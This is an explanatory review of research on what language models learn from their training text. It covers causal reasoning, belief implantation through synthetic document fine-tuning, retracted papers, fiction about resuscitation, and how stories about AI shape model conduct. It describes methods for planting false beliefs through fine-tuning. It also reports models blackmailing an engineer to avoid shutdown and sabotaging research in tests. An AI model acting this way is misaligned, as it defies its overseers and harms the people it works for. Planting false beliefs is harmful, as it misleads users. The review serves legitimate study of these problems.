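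Mai and colleagues also tested whether models infer connections between events that may be unrelated. In one of two scenarios, a surge of emails came before a decision about a promotion. Participants rated the connection from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". Across both scenarios, people's average rating was 4.3 and GPT-5.2's was 6.2. GPT-5.2's rating fell to 2.6 when the order of events counted against a connection and rose to 7.0 when records proved one. The model responded to the evidence, but it rated a suggestive sequence of events almost as highly as a proven connection. Concluding that a remedy worked because "I took it, then I felt better" is a similar error, although the study did not test any remedies.

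Models reason more carefully when the prompt states what causes what. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models a set of problems that 48 students had already answered. In each problem, either of two causes could produce the same effect. For example, rain and a sprinkler can both make a lawn wet, so if the lawn is wet, learning that it rained makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on. People usually make too small an adjustment, and most of the models made a larger one. A reader of testimonials needs the same kind of reasoning, because learning that colds clear up by themselves should reduce the credit a cold remedy gets for a recovery.

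Dettki and colleagues also found that most of the models relied heavily on the causes named in the prompt, while the students allowed more for causes that weren't mentioned. Testimonials name the remedy but seldom mention that the illness might have passed anyway. A model that considers only the stated causes may therefore overestimate the remedy's effect, even if it would reason correctly when the prompt mentioned the alternative. The prompts did not say whether to consider other causes, so part of the difference may come from how the models and the students interpreted the instructions.

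## Whether warnings and retractions survive training

Language models can reject many famous myths because people have published corrections. Some corrections are articles written to deny the claim. Others are labels on an otherwise unchanged text, such as the notice a journal adds when it retracts (withdraws) a paper. People who read the notice know to distrust the paper, but a model trained to predict both the notice and the paper could still learn to treat the paper's claims as true.

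To find out whether it does, researchers fine-tune models on false documents, with and without warnings, and then ask about the claims.

### Implanting a false belief

Synthetic document fine-tuning means fine-tuning a model on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant 24 false claims, usually one per model. For each claim, they described a world where it was true, such as one where bakers make cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the result.

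A model could learn to repeat such a claim without relying on it for anything else, so Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply the model held the belief. They gave it tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they trained a classifier on the model's activations for ordinary true and false statements, and used it to check whether the implanted claim resembled the true or the false ones.

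Most of the implanted beliefs persisted under these tests. When the researchers put the false claim in the prompt instead, the model used it in its work but often abandoned it when challenged. More time to reason did not help the fine-tuned models, which abandoned the false claim partway through in at most 10% of cases. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were weaker. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

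Slocum and colleagues then added warnings to the documents. One version began with a line stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Another also listed the false parts. Both warnings weakened the models' belief in the most implausible claims but had little or no effect on the others. The models could understand the warnings, since they easily identified a document as untrustworthy when the researchers put it in the prompt and asked whether it could be trusted.

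Belief was also about as strong whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. We would expect a difference if models learn which sources to trust, but all the documents in a set agreed, so they gave no reason to prefer one institution over another.

### Documents marked as false

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested much heavier warnings in *Negation Neglect*. They invented six claims, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. They generated documents that presented each claim as true, then added several sentences at the start and end saying that the content was false and that nobody should believe it.

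The main experiment used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model from Alibaba, with a separate copy for each claim. Mayne and colleagues asked 50 questions per claim, some designed to detect a model that only repeats the claim. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

| What the model learned from | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents about the claim | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
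| Fine-tuning on documents marked as false | 88.6% |
| Fine-tuning on documents that also gave the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Fine-tuning on documents that denied the claim within the sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims) |
| Documents marked as false, in context only | 15.3% |

The warnings lowered the belief rate by less than four percentage points. The rate was similarly high when a warning came before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Yet the model could understand the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when it read the marked documents in context.

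Stating the correct fact helped more. The average belief rate fell to 39.9% when the documents added that the American sprinter Noah Lyles had won the race and corrected the other claims in the same way. The rate stayed highest for the more plausible claims, which would also be the most likely to appear in a misleading health article or a flawed study.

The most effective method was to rewrite the documents to describe the claim as a myth, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold." The model learned the denial from these sentences, but it learned the false claim from the original sentence with a warning above it, even though both versions give a human reader the same information.

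The 7% in the table is the belief rate for a claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, is a dentist. The model denied this in open-ended answers but still tended to write "dentist" when it filled in a blank. It had read his name beside that word many times, and the belief rate fell to 1.6% when Mayne and colleagues stopped training the model to predict words about dentistry.

Some models have a similar difficulty with simple sentences. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined statements that a city is not in a given country. Before fine-tuning, the internal signal that separated true from false statements in OLMo 2 and Apertus tracked whether the city was in the country, regardless of the word "not". Both models answered "False" almost every time until fine-tuning corrected them. The pretrained versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged such statements perfectly.

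Other labels also failed when Mayne and colleagues tried four kinds on a smaller Qwen model, including a label saying that the document was fictional and one saying that the claim had a 3% chance of being true. With every kind, the average belief rate rose from 12% to more than 97%. Warnings were similarly ineffective in every model they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

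Warnings about behaviour could fail in the same way. Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a note that the model should not respond like this. The note made little difference to how often one Qwen model picked up the bad behaviour, but it did make a difference for some other models.

### Why the warnings fail

One possible explanation is that a model has to believe the claim to predict the documents well. If a text mentions Sheeran's gold medal in every paragraph, a model that expects the medal can predict each paragraph more easily. Mayne and colleagues tested this explanation with a claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015.

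In the first phase, they fine-tuned a model on heavily marked documents together with 150 questions about the claim. The original model wrote the answers, so they denied the eruption or did not mention it. The fine-tuned model learned to predict the documents and still denied the claim when asked. Its average penalty on unseen documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as for a model trained without the questions, so it did not need to believe in the eruption to predict the text.

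In the second phase, the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the same documents, and the belief rate quickly rose. Better prediction can't explain the rise, because the model was already predicting the documents as well as a model that believed the claim would. Mayne and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning has a built-in tendency to settle on treating the claim as true, and that this tendency is stronger for plausible claims. They don't know where this tendency comes from.

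Two other results suggest that whether a model comes to believe a false claim depends partly on whether it has to supply the claim from its own weights. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations whose instructions set out a false claim, called it false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they later removed the instructions, the model did not believe the claim. Mayne and colleagues describe a short experiment, not included in their paper, in which they put a paragraph about the claim before each document but did not train the model to predict that paragraph. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, even though they still trained it on the whole document.

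In both cases the model could copy the claim from the text it was given, so storing the claim was less useful. That may be why the instruction to pretend worked when ordinary warnings did not. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

### Does the same thing happen in pretraining?

In an online discussion, readers of *Negation Neglect* objected that if models ignored every label in their training data, they should treat Harry Potter as a real person. This is a good reason to doubt that the result describes pretraining. Mayne and colleagues replied that many documents discuss Harry Potter as a series of books and films, so a model does not need a label on the story itself to learn that he is fictional.

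They also described two results that appear only in their comments. In one experiment, half of the documents supported a claim and half denied it in the same sentence that stated it. One author, citing the figure from memory, said the final belief rate was close to zero for the more far-fetched claims. In another, they fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on documents about a fictional earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. The model often mentioned the earthquake in its reasoning, then dismissed it as the plot of a film. Adding warnings did not noticeably increase these dismissals, and the author later suspected that the training was too weak.

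The first of these results supports a related objection, that pretraining data contains many documents that disagree with each other. A model that learned only the false version would predict the accurate documents badly. But in the main experiment, thousands of documents repeated one claim, and nothing else in the fine-tuning text stated the truth in its own words. Slocum and colleagues usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to implant a belief, and few false claims on the web have that many documents supporting them and none disputing them.

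The training method may also matter. One reader suggested training on a larger and more varied set of texts, with a learning rate (how far each training step changes the weights) closer to that of pretraining. The researchers agreed that this could change the result. Other readers pointed out that the researchers had trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In an appendix, the researchers report that the result held when they varied the number of added weights, but they did not try training all the model's weights.

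Mayne and colleagues suspect that models have rarely seen documents annotated this way and so have not learned what the annotations imply. If so, a developer could teach them by including many marked falsehoods in pretraining alongside documents that explain the truth. The paper's appendix reports a small attempt at this, with mixed or negative results.

A more familiar kind of warning might work better, but there is little evidence for this. The online writer gabeorosan reported in *gabeorosan's shortform* that a model's belief in one claim fell when the warning credited the text to a known novelist or quoted an expert's denial. After a reader objected, gabeorosan attributed most of the difference to wording that taught the model to disbelieve that claim.

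### Corrected posts and the decisions that follow

A more realistic experiment used misinformation that had circulated on Facebook. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for a range of offences, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a Qwen model on 100 passages from the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on unrelated text. The passages made up less than 2% of the training text.

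The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, using 12 prompts, ten of which did not mention arson. Models trained on the false posts said in 15 of 36 answers that police had made arrests for arson, compared with three answers from models trained on the corrected posts and one from models trained on the unrelated text. Some answers left out the inflated number, 183, but still said that there had been arrests, so a fact-checker who looked only for that number would have missed them.

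The corrected posts did little harm, which fits the idea that models learn denials and corrections best when the text itself contains them. But each model saw only one version of the posts. On the web, false posts stay up after someone publishes a correction, and a model trains on both.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether a false answer leads to a wrong decision. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In a guessing game, each model then answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight city cards.

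After training on false statements, the models preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time on direct tests. In the game, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements. The false training also caused other mistakes. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the rule picked the right card 88% of the time after true training and 62% after false training, and fewer than half of the additional errors were picks of the false capital. Later training on the true facts restored the models' direct answers but did not fully repair the decisions in the game.

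A high belief rate on direct questions can therefore overstate how much a model relies on a claim, and a low one can hide lasting damage. The gap between belief rate and reliance probably depends on the training text. Tian and Rizoiu used short, repetitive statements, whereas Slocum and colleagues found that widely varied documents made a false belief spread much further into related tasks.

### Retracted papers

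A retracted paper resembles the documents in *Negation Neglect*, because the journal adds a notice and leaves the claims below it unchanged. In the online discussion, Mayne and colleagues said they had run rough early tests on retracted papers. In some cases a model repeated a paper's conclusion when asked about the subject, but identified it as retracted when asked about the paper itself. They did not publish these tests, because a model may also have been trained on copies without the notice, or on news stories about the retraction.

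Other researchers have tested chatbots on retracted papers without controlling the models' training data. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues chose 217 widely discussed papers, most of them retracted and the rest corrected or under suspicion. They gave GPT-4o mini each paper's title and abstract 30 times and asked it to judge the quality of the research. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. On a scale of one to four stars, 73% of the papers averaged more than three ("internationally excellent").

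The researchers also took 61 claims from retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were at least partly favourable. The model called 12 of the claims true every time. One of these, about the earliest known species of cheetah, was based on a forged fossil, and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012.

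Not all of those favourable answers were wrong. A finding from a bad study can still be true, and other research may support it. Thelwall and colleagues left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, which don't make a finding false, but they could not check every remaining claim.

The model consistently rejected or doubted five of the 61 claims, three of them about COVID-19. Many articles had argued against those claims in their own words, the kind of correction that worked in *Negation Neglect*. OpenAI may also have trained the model to be careful about COVID-19, so the result does not show which kind of text led the model to reject or doubt the claims.

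A model trained on a retraction notice might still not mention the retraction when asked about a paper's quality. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), Thelwall therefore gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers and asked directly whether they had been retracted. Journals had retracted the papers before October 2023, early enough for the notices to be in the training data. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

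The models had learned something about retractions, because they wrongly called ordinary papers retracted only about 0.1% of the time. All three recognised the same 14 retracted papers, when by chance they would have agreed on about one at most. But their explanations for the retractions were usually wrong. They also could not make up for a missing retraction notice by finding the flaws themselves. When Thelwall asked whether ordinary published articles contained clear errors in their methods, the models said yes for most articles in every journal.

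Chatbots with access to newer or external information do better, but not reliably. Yao, Gu and colleagues (*AI misuse of retracted literature*, 2025) gave three of them 93 conclusions from retracted stem cell papers and asked them to name the study behind each one.

| Chatbot | Used a retracted paper | Recognised the retraction | Invented a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
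| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

Because the questions asked for a particular study, naming the retracted paper was the right answer if the chatbot also gave a warning. ChatGPT gave one in about 60% of the answers that used a retracted paper. DeepSeek's figure in the first column is low because it nearly always made up a study instead. Chauhan cites this experiment as showing that the three chatbots used 84 of the 93 papers, but 84 is the number that at least one of them used, and it doesn't reflect how often they mentioned the retraction.

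Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues ran a broader test in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. In mid-2025 they asked the free versions of nine AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, starting with the general topic and ending with why the journal had retracted the paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools built for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not answer all five correctly for any paper.

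When the researchers asked only about the topic, the tools brought up the retracted paper without a warning in two to eight of the 15 cases. These figures may make the tools look better than they are, because a tool that didn't find the paper made no error on those questions. But the scoring also counted an answer as wrong if it called a paper "heavily criticized" without saying that the journal had retracted it.

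In Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Thelwall points out that a conscientious author might save time by pasting a whole reference list into a chatbot to check for retractions. The results above suggest that this would miss many of them, at least with the models tested.

Models respond to a retraction notice when it is in the prompt. Three papers in Thelwall's set of ordinary articles had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models identified them in eight of nine attempts. Thelwall and colleagues also mistakenly submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts, and GPT-4o mini gave the notices average scores of 1.01 and 1.13 stars, close to the lowest possible. A system that looks up each paper's status and puts it in the prompt would therefore avoid much of the problem.

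Chauhan proposes to reward "AI scientist" systems for doing this, with the score:

1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations used as support)

A report with 50 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, would score 0.98. That fairly describes its reference list, but the main conclusion might rest on the retracted paper. A better score would give more weight to the citations that the conclusion depends on.

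Looking up papers does not help when a model answers from memory. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) examines whether developers can remove individual claims after training, and gives an example in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct still repeats an invalidated claim. Developers could also act before training, by leaving out retracted papers or rewriting them so that the sentences themselves deny the claims.

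Researchers could use the OLMo models to test the effect of retraction notices directly, because the models' training text is public. A co-author of *Negation Neglect* suggested searching that text for examples. For each retracted paper, researchers could count the copies with a notice, the copies without one and the other documents that deny the finding. If notices work in pretraining, models should repeat a finding less often when more of the paper's copies carry a notice, after controlling for the number of separate denials.

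## Fiction as a source of false and true causal lessons

When the hero of a thriller jumps from a fourth-floor window and sprints away, the scene describes an action and an outcome, and a person or a language model could learn from it that people can do this. Nobody will retract the scene the way a journal can retract a paper, because novelists, unlike scientists, don't claim that what they describe really happened.

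Fiction writers choose outcomes to suit the plot. In a heist film, for example, an absurd plan gets the gang into the vault because the story depends on it. Suppose writers let a hero's plan work nine times out of ten, whether it is careful or reckless. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a thousand such stories give no evidence about whether reckless plans work, and anyone who took them as reports would put the success rate at 90%. Correcting for missing failures doesn't help here, because the failed robberies that would balance a heist film never took place, whereas someone could in principle track down the bold firms that closed.

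Coincidences matter more in fiction than in life for a similar reason. If a character meets a stranger on a train in chapter one, the stranger will probably turn out to be important, because otherwise the writer would have left the meeting out. Writers also make injuries heal when it suits the plot. A fictional detective knocked out for an hour wakes with a headache and carries on, whereas a real person unconscious for that long may have a serious brain injury.

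The same thriller gets most other things right. Rain makes the road slippery, an insulted man loses his temper, and a liar worries about being caught. Writers need these regularities so that readers can follow the plot. Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) point out in *Memory of Fictional Information* that a story can combine invented events with real causal properties and believable reactions, so a reader has to sort the true from the invented piece by piece. Stories are probably more reliable about the small steps between events than about how things turn out, because the needs of the plot shape the ending more.

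### Resuscitation on television

Doctors have measured the difference between fiction and reality for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and other emergency treatment for someone whose heart has stopped. For *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation on Television*, Diem, Lantos and Tulsky (1996) watched 97 episodes of three American programmes, the hospital dramas *ER* and *Chicago Hope* and the series *Rescue 911*, which re-enacted real rescues.

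| Programme | Resuscitations | Clearly left hospital alive | Revived, later fate not shown | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ER* | 31 | 0 | 18 | 13 |
| *Chicago Hope* | 11 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| *Rescue 911* | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Diem and colleagues found that 67% of patients given CPR on television survived to leave hospital. In the medical literature of the time, survival rates ranged from 2% to 30% for people whose hearts stopped outside a hospital and from 6.5% to 15% for those already in one.

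The 67% figure includes *Rescue 911* and assumes that all 18 *ER* patients whose fate viewers never learned survived, as the programme usually implied. In the two dramas alone, 22 of 42 patients (52%) survived on that assumption, but only four (10%) did if all 18 died. The most misleading survival rate therefore came from *Rescue 911*, which was about real people. Its makers had chosen successful rescues, so the distortion came from selective reporting rather than invention.

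Television patients also differed from real ones. About two thirds were children, teenagers or young adults, and a heart problem caused only 28% of their cardiac arrests, compared with 75–95% in reality. These differences make the survival rates hard to compare, although real patients whose hearts stopped because of an injury were not especially likely to survive.

Patients in these programmes also almost always either recovered or died, whereas many real survivors have brain damage. The only survivor with an obvious disability was a real teenager on *Rescue 911*. A family who learned about CPR from these programmes would not know about the risk of brain damage, which makes it hard to decide whether to attempt CPR.

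Later studies also mostly found higher survival after cardiac arrest on television than in reality. Bitter, Patel and Hinyard (2021) found in *Depiction of Resuscitation on Medical Dramas* that 32% of television patients whose cardiac arrests had medical causes, rather than injuries, survived with good brain function, compared with 6.9% in a large American registry. Age could explain part of the gap, since only 8.5% of these television patients were elderly, compared with 51% of the real ones. In Brazil, according to *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Brazilian medical television shows*, 43.3% of television patients survived a cardiac arrest in hospital, compared with 17.4% in reality.

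The most recent count of survival after CPR covers *The Pitt*, an American drama that critics have praised for its realism. Kulyk, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating cardiopulmonary resuscitation in "The Pitt"*, found that viewers learned the outcome for 13 patients, six of whom (46%) left hospital alive. The real figure is about 25% for cardiac arrests in hospital and 10% for those elsewhere. The comparison is rough because it rests on only 13 patients.

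*The Pitt* does better on technique. Its doctors put their hands in the right place in 15 of 16 resuscitations, and they never make the mistake of shocking a patient whose heart shows no electrical activity. But they compress the chest at the right speed in only three of the 16, partly because real compressions would injure the actors. A viewer could therefore learn where to put their hands and get the wrong idea of the patient's chances from the same scene.

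Fiction sometimes understates survival. Kulyk and colleagues list an earlier count of 96 resuscitations in *Star Trek*, in which only 12% of patients regained a heartbeat, compared with about 33% in a European registry of cardiac arrests outside hospital. Writers also need some characters to die for the plot, so a reader can't correct for fiction by lowering every survival rate by the same amount.

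### What people take from stories

These counts of what viewers see don't measure what they come to believe. Diem and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of patients over 62 said they had got information about CPR from television. *A critical review of the factors leading to cardiopulmonary resuscitation* reports that most laypeople greatly overestimate survival after CPR and names television as one reason. But surveys like these can't show how much television contributes, because people who never watch hospital dramas may be too optimistic as well.

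Experiments give better evidence that people learn false facts from fiction. Gander and colleagues describe one in which people knew they were reading a fictional story and still came to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, although the Pacific is larger. They also give examples of false causal lessons that people might pick up, such as concluding from a novel that mental illness is contagious, or from a cartoon that violence does not seriously hurt anyone.

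Gander and colleagues propose that people keep fact and fiction apart in memory in three ways. They judge whether the content is plausible, they remember where they came across it, and they may have linked it in memory with the idea of fiction. Plausibility is enough to rule out a dragon, but not a patient who recovers in a realistic television hospital drama, so the viewer has to remember that the patient was on television. Diem made a similar point in a Duke Health announcement, saying that such dramas mislead because they look realistic in many respects.

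Telling people that a story is fictional may not make them read it more carefully. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) gave more than 1,700 people one short story each, described as either fictional or based on true events. The description made no measurable difference to how absorbed readers were, how much they liked the story or how well they remembered its events. Hartung and colleagues did not test whether readers believed anything in the stories, so a label could still affect what people conclude later. Mayne and colleagues found that labelling a document as fictional did not stop fine-tuning from implanting its claims in language models.

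Disbelieving all fiction would be a mistake too. In *Taking the unreal seriously*, Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) note that people learn real facts from historical novels and children's books. They also mention the worry that jurors get their idea of the justice system from television dramas such as *Law and Order*. A juror could learn what a cross-examination is from an episode that also leaves them with the false belief that witnesses often confess during one.

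### Telling real things from fictional ones

Language models are good at recognising famous fiction. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They paired each fictional thing with a real one of the same type, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. In a second set, the fictional things were ones that the researchers had made up, such as "orrenite", paired with the real mineral olivine. Each set had 24 pairs. The researchers asked whether each thing was real or fictional, measured the probability that the model gave to "real", and calculated:

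separation = average probability of "real" for the real things − average probability of "real" for the fictional things

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model can't tell them apart. The researchers also tested 25 copies of the model, each fine-tuned on 10,000 documents that confidently presented one false fact as true.

| Fictional things | Original model | After training on a false fact (average) |
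|---|---|---|
| Famous, such as Hogwarts | 0.992 | 0.925 |
| Made up for the test, such as orrenite | 0.938 | 0.620 |

The fine-tuned models became more willing to accept made-up things, whose average probability of being real rose from 0.01 to 0.34, but did not begin to doubt real ones. Each model had learned only one false fact, yet the effect spread to a whole list of unfamiliar names. Famous fiction was less affected, probably because so many other texts discuss it, whereas a model can judge orrenite only by how the name sounds.

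Familiar fiction also changes what models say about the real world less than statements with made-up names do. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, put 100 statements in a prompt and then asked 21 models about separate true statements. Some prompts used familiar fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, the cartoon city where SpongeBob lives. Others used made-up names. The made-up names generally led the models to reject more of the true statements they had previously accepted, often more than half.

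Neither experiment tests whether a model can identify which of a story's causal lessons are false. Thousands of pages describe Sherlock Holmes as Arthur Conan Doyle's creation, but far fewer explain that a detective who inferred a man's life story from the scratches on his watch would usually be wrong.

Holmes's anger when someone deceives him and his lucky guesses are both fictional, but only the anger is a good guide to how people behave. A model that discounted the whole book would lose the true lessons along with the false ones. *Rescue 911* has the opposite problem, because its patients were all real but their survival rate was still misleading.

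Resuscitation should be one of the easier cases for models, since doctors have published both the real survival rates and the errors in television's version. Still, a model that can give the right figure may not apply it. Diem and colleagues imagine an 85-year-old woman with advanced breast cancer who expects CPR to work as well for her as for a 23-year-old on television. A model might quote a medical study if asked for her chance of survival, but assume that she would survive if her daughter asked how to prepare for her mother's return home after CPR. *Cancer-Myth* found that models often fail to correct false assumptions in patients' questions, so a test of whether models overestimate survival as television does would need both kinds of question.

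### Training with and without novels

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trained two versions of BERT, a language model Google introduced in 2018, to find out what fiction contributes to a model. BERT learns to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. One version trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels, many of them romance, fantasy and thrillers. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted the hidden word in text outside its training data.

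| Test text | Trained on Wikipedia only | Trained on Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65% | 63% |
| Novels | 54% | 66% |

Adding novels to the training data made the model much better on novels and slightly worse on Wikipedia. The version with novels was also trained on a quarter less Wikipedia text, so the slight decline doesn't show that fiction damaged the model's knowledge.

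Even on Wikipedia, the version trained with novels was better at a few dozen words, including pronouns such as "you" and "she", verbs such as "know" and "want", and words for possibilities, such as "could" and "would". It was worse at some personal names. Roland and So then looked for the passages in novels outside the training data where training on fiction had helped most. All of the top 50, each by a different author, had more than one character, and the characters often inferred from a gesture or expression what someone else wanted. In one, a man clenches his jaw and the woman he loves can tell that he wants to argue.

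This supports the idea that a model can learn about ordinary human reactions from novels. But the test measures how well a model predicts what novelists write, whether or not real people behave that way. A model could learn that a clenched jaw signals an argument because it often does in real life, or because romance writers like the phrase. Most of the top passages also came from a turning point in the plot, where fiction is likely to be least reliable about outcomes. Roland and So measured word prediction and did not ask either version of the model about causes, so their results do not show whether the novels made the model's causal beliefs better or worse.

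### Stories about AI

Many science fiction stories are about AI, and they can influence how a language model itself behaves. When a prompt describes the model as an AI assistant, the model predicts what an AI assistant would do next, and that prediction can become its behaviour. If most of the AIs in its training text deceive their makers, the model may do the same.

Researchers at Anthropic suspect that this has happened. In earlier tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude, Anthropic's model, treated such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. As evidence, the paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a test about sabotaging cancer research when the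 prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its safety training seems to have been partly tied to its own name.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change those expectations with more fiction. They had a model write about 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of stories about AIs that follow Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The stories were clearly fictional, and the researchers did not ask for any about blackmail. A pretrained model fine-tuned on the stories and then on ordinary conversations misbehaved significantly less than one fine-tuned only on the conversations. In a larger experiment, a mixture of stories and documents about the principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

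These results show that stories can change a model's conduct, but not that science fiction caused the blackmail, because good examples could improve a model's behaviour whatever had made it bad. Kutasov and colleagues call science fiction the most likely source, but they did not train a model without it. The improvement also doesn't depend on fiction. Training Claude on conversations in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on these tests to about zero.

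Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to testing the cause by varying the pretraining data of four models, each with 6.9 billion weights. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most of the material about AI filtered out. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then answered questions that described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning against what the AI's developers or users would want. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

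| Pretraining text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing the material about AI made the model choose the misaligned action less often, which is evidence that what people write about AI makes models behave worse. Adding more bad examples had a much weaker effect, raising the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points in situations like those in the documents and not at all in others. This may be because the web already contains plenty of similar text. Good examples helped in both kinds of situation, so the model did more than memorise which answer to give.

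These results are limited, though, because Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and because choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

The effect of bad examples also changed with later training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to recognise it. When they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, however, some of the harm lasted.

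It is hard to tell how much of these effects came from science fiction, because the added documents mixed science fiction and film plots with research papers, news articles and textbook chapters. The filter also removed both kinds of text, including sober discussions of AI and stories about villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Careful research on how an AI might deceive people could have influenced the model as much as fiction did.

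An AI character's reasoning may matter more than how its story ends. The documents about well-behaved AIs often described one that considered the misaligned action and gave its reasons for rejecting it. Kutasov and colleagues found that reasons made a large difference in conversations. Training on about 10,000 examples in which Claude turned down a chance to misbehave lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included more reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. If the same is true of fiction, a story about an AI that considers cheating and explains why it won't should do more good than one about an AI that is never tempted.
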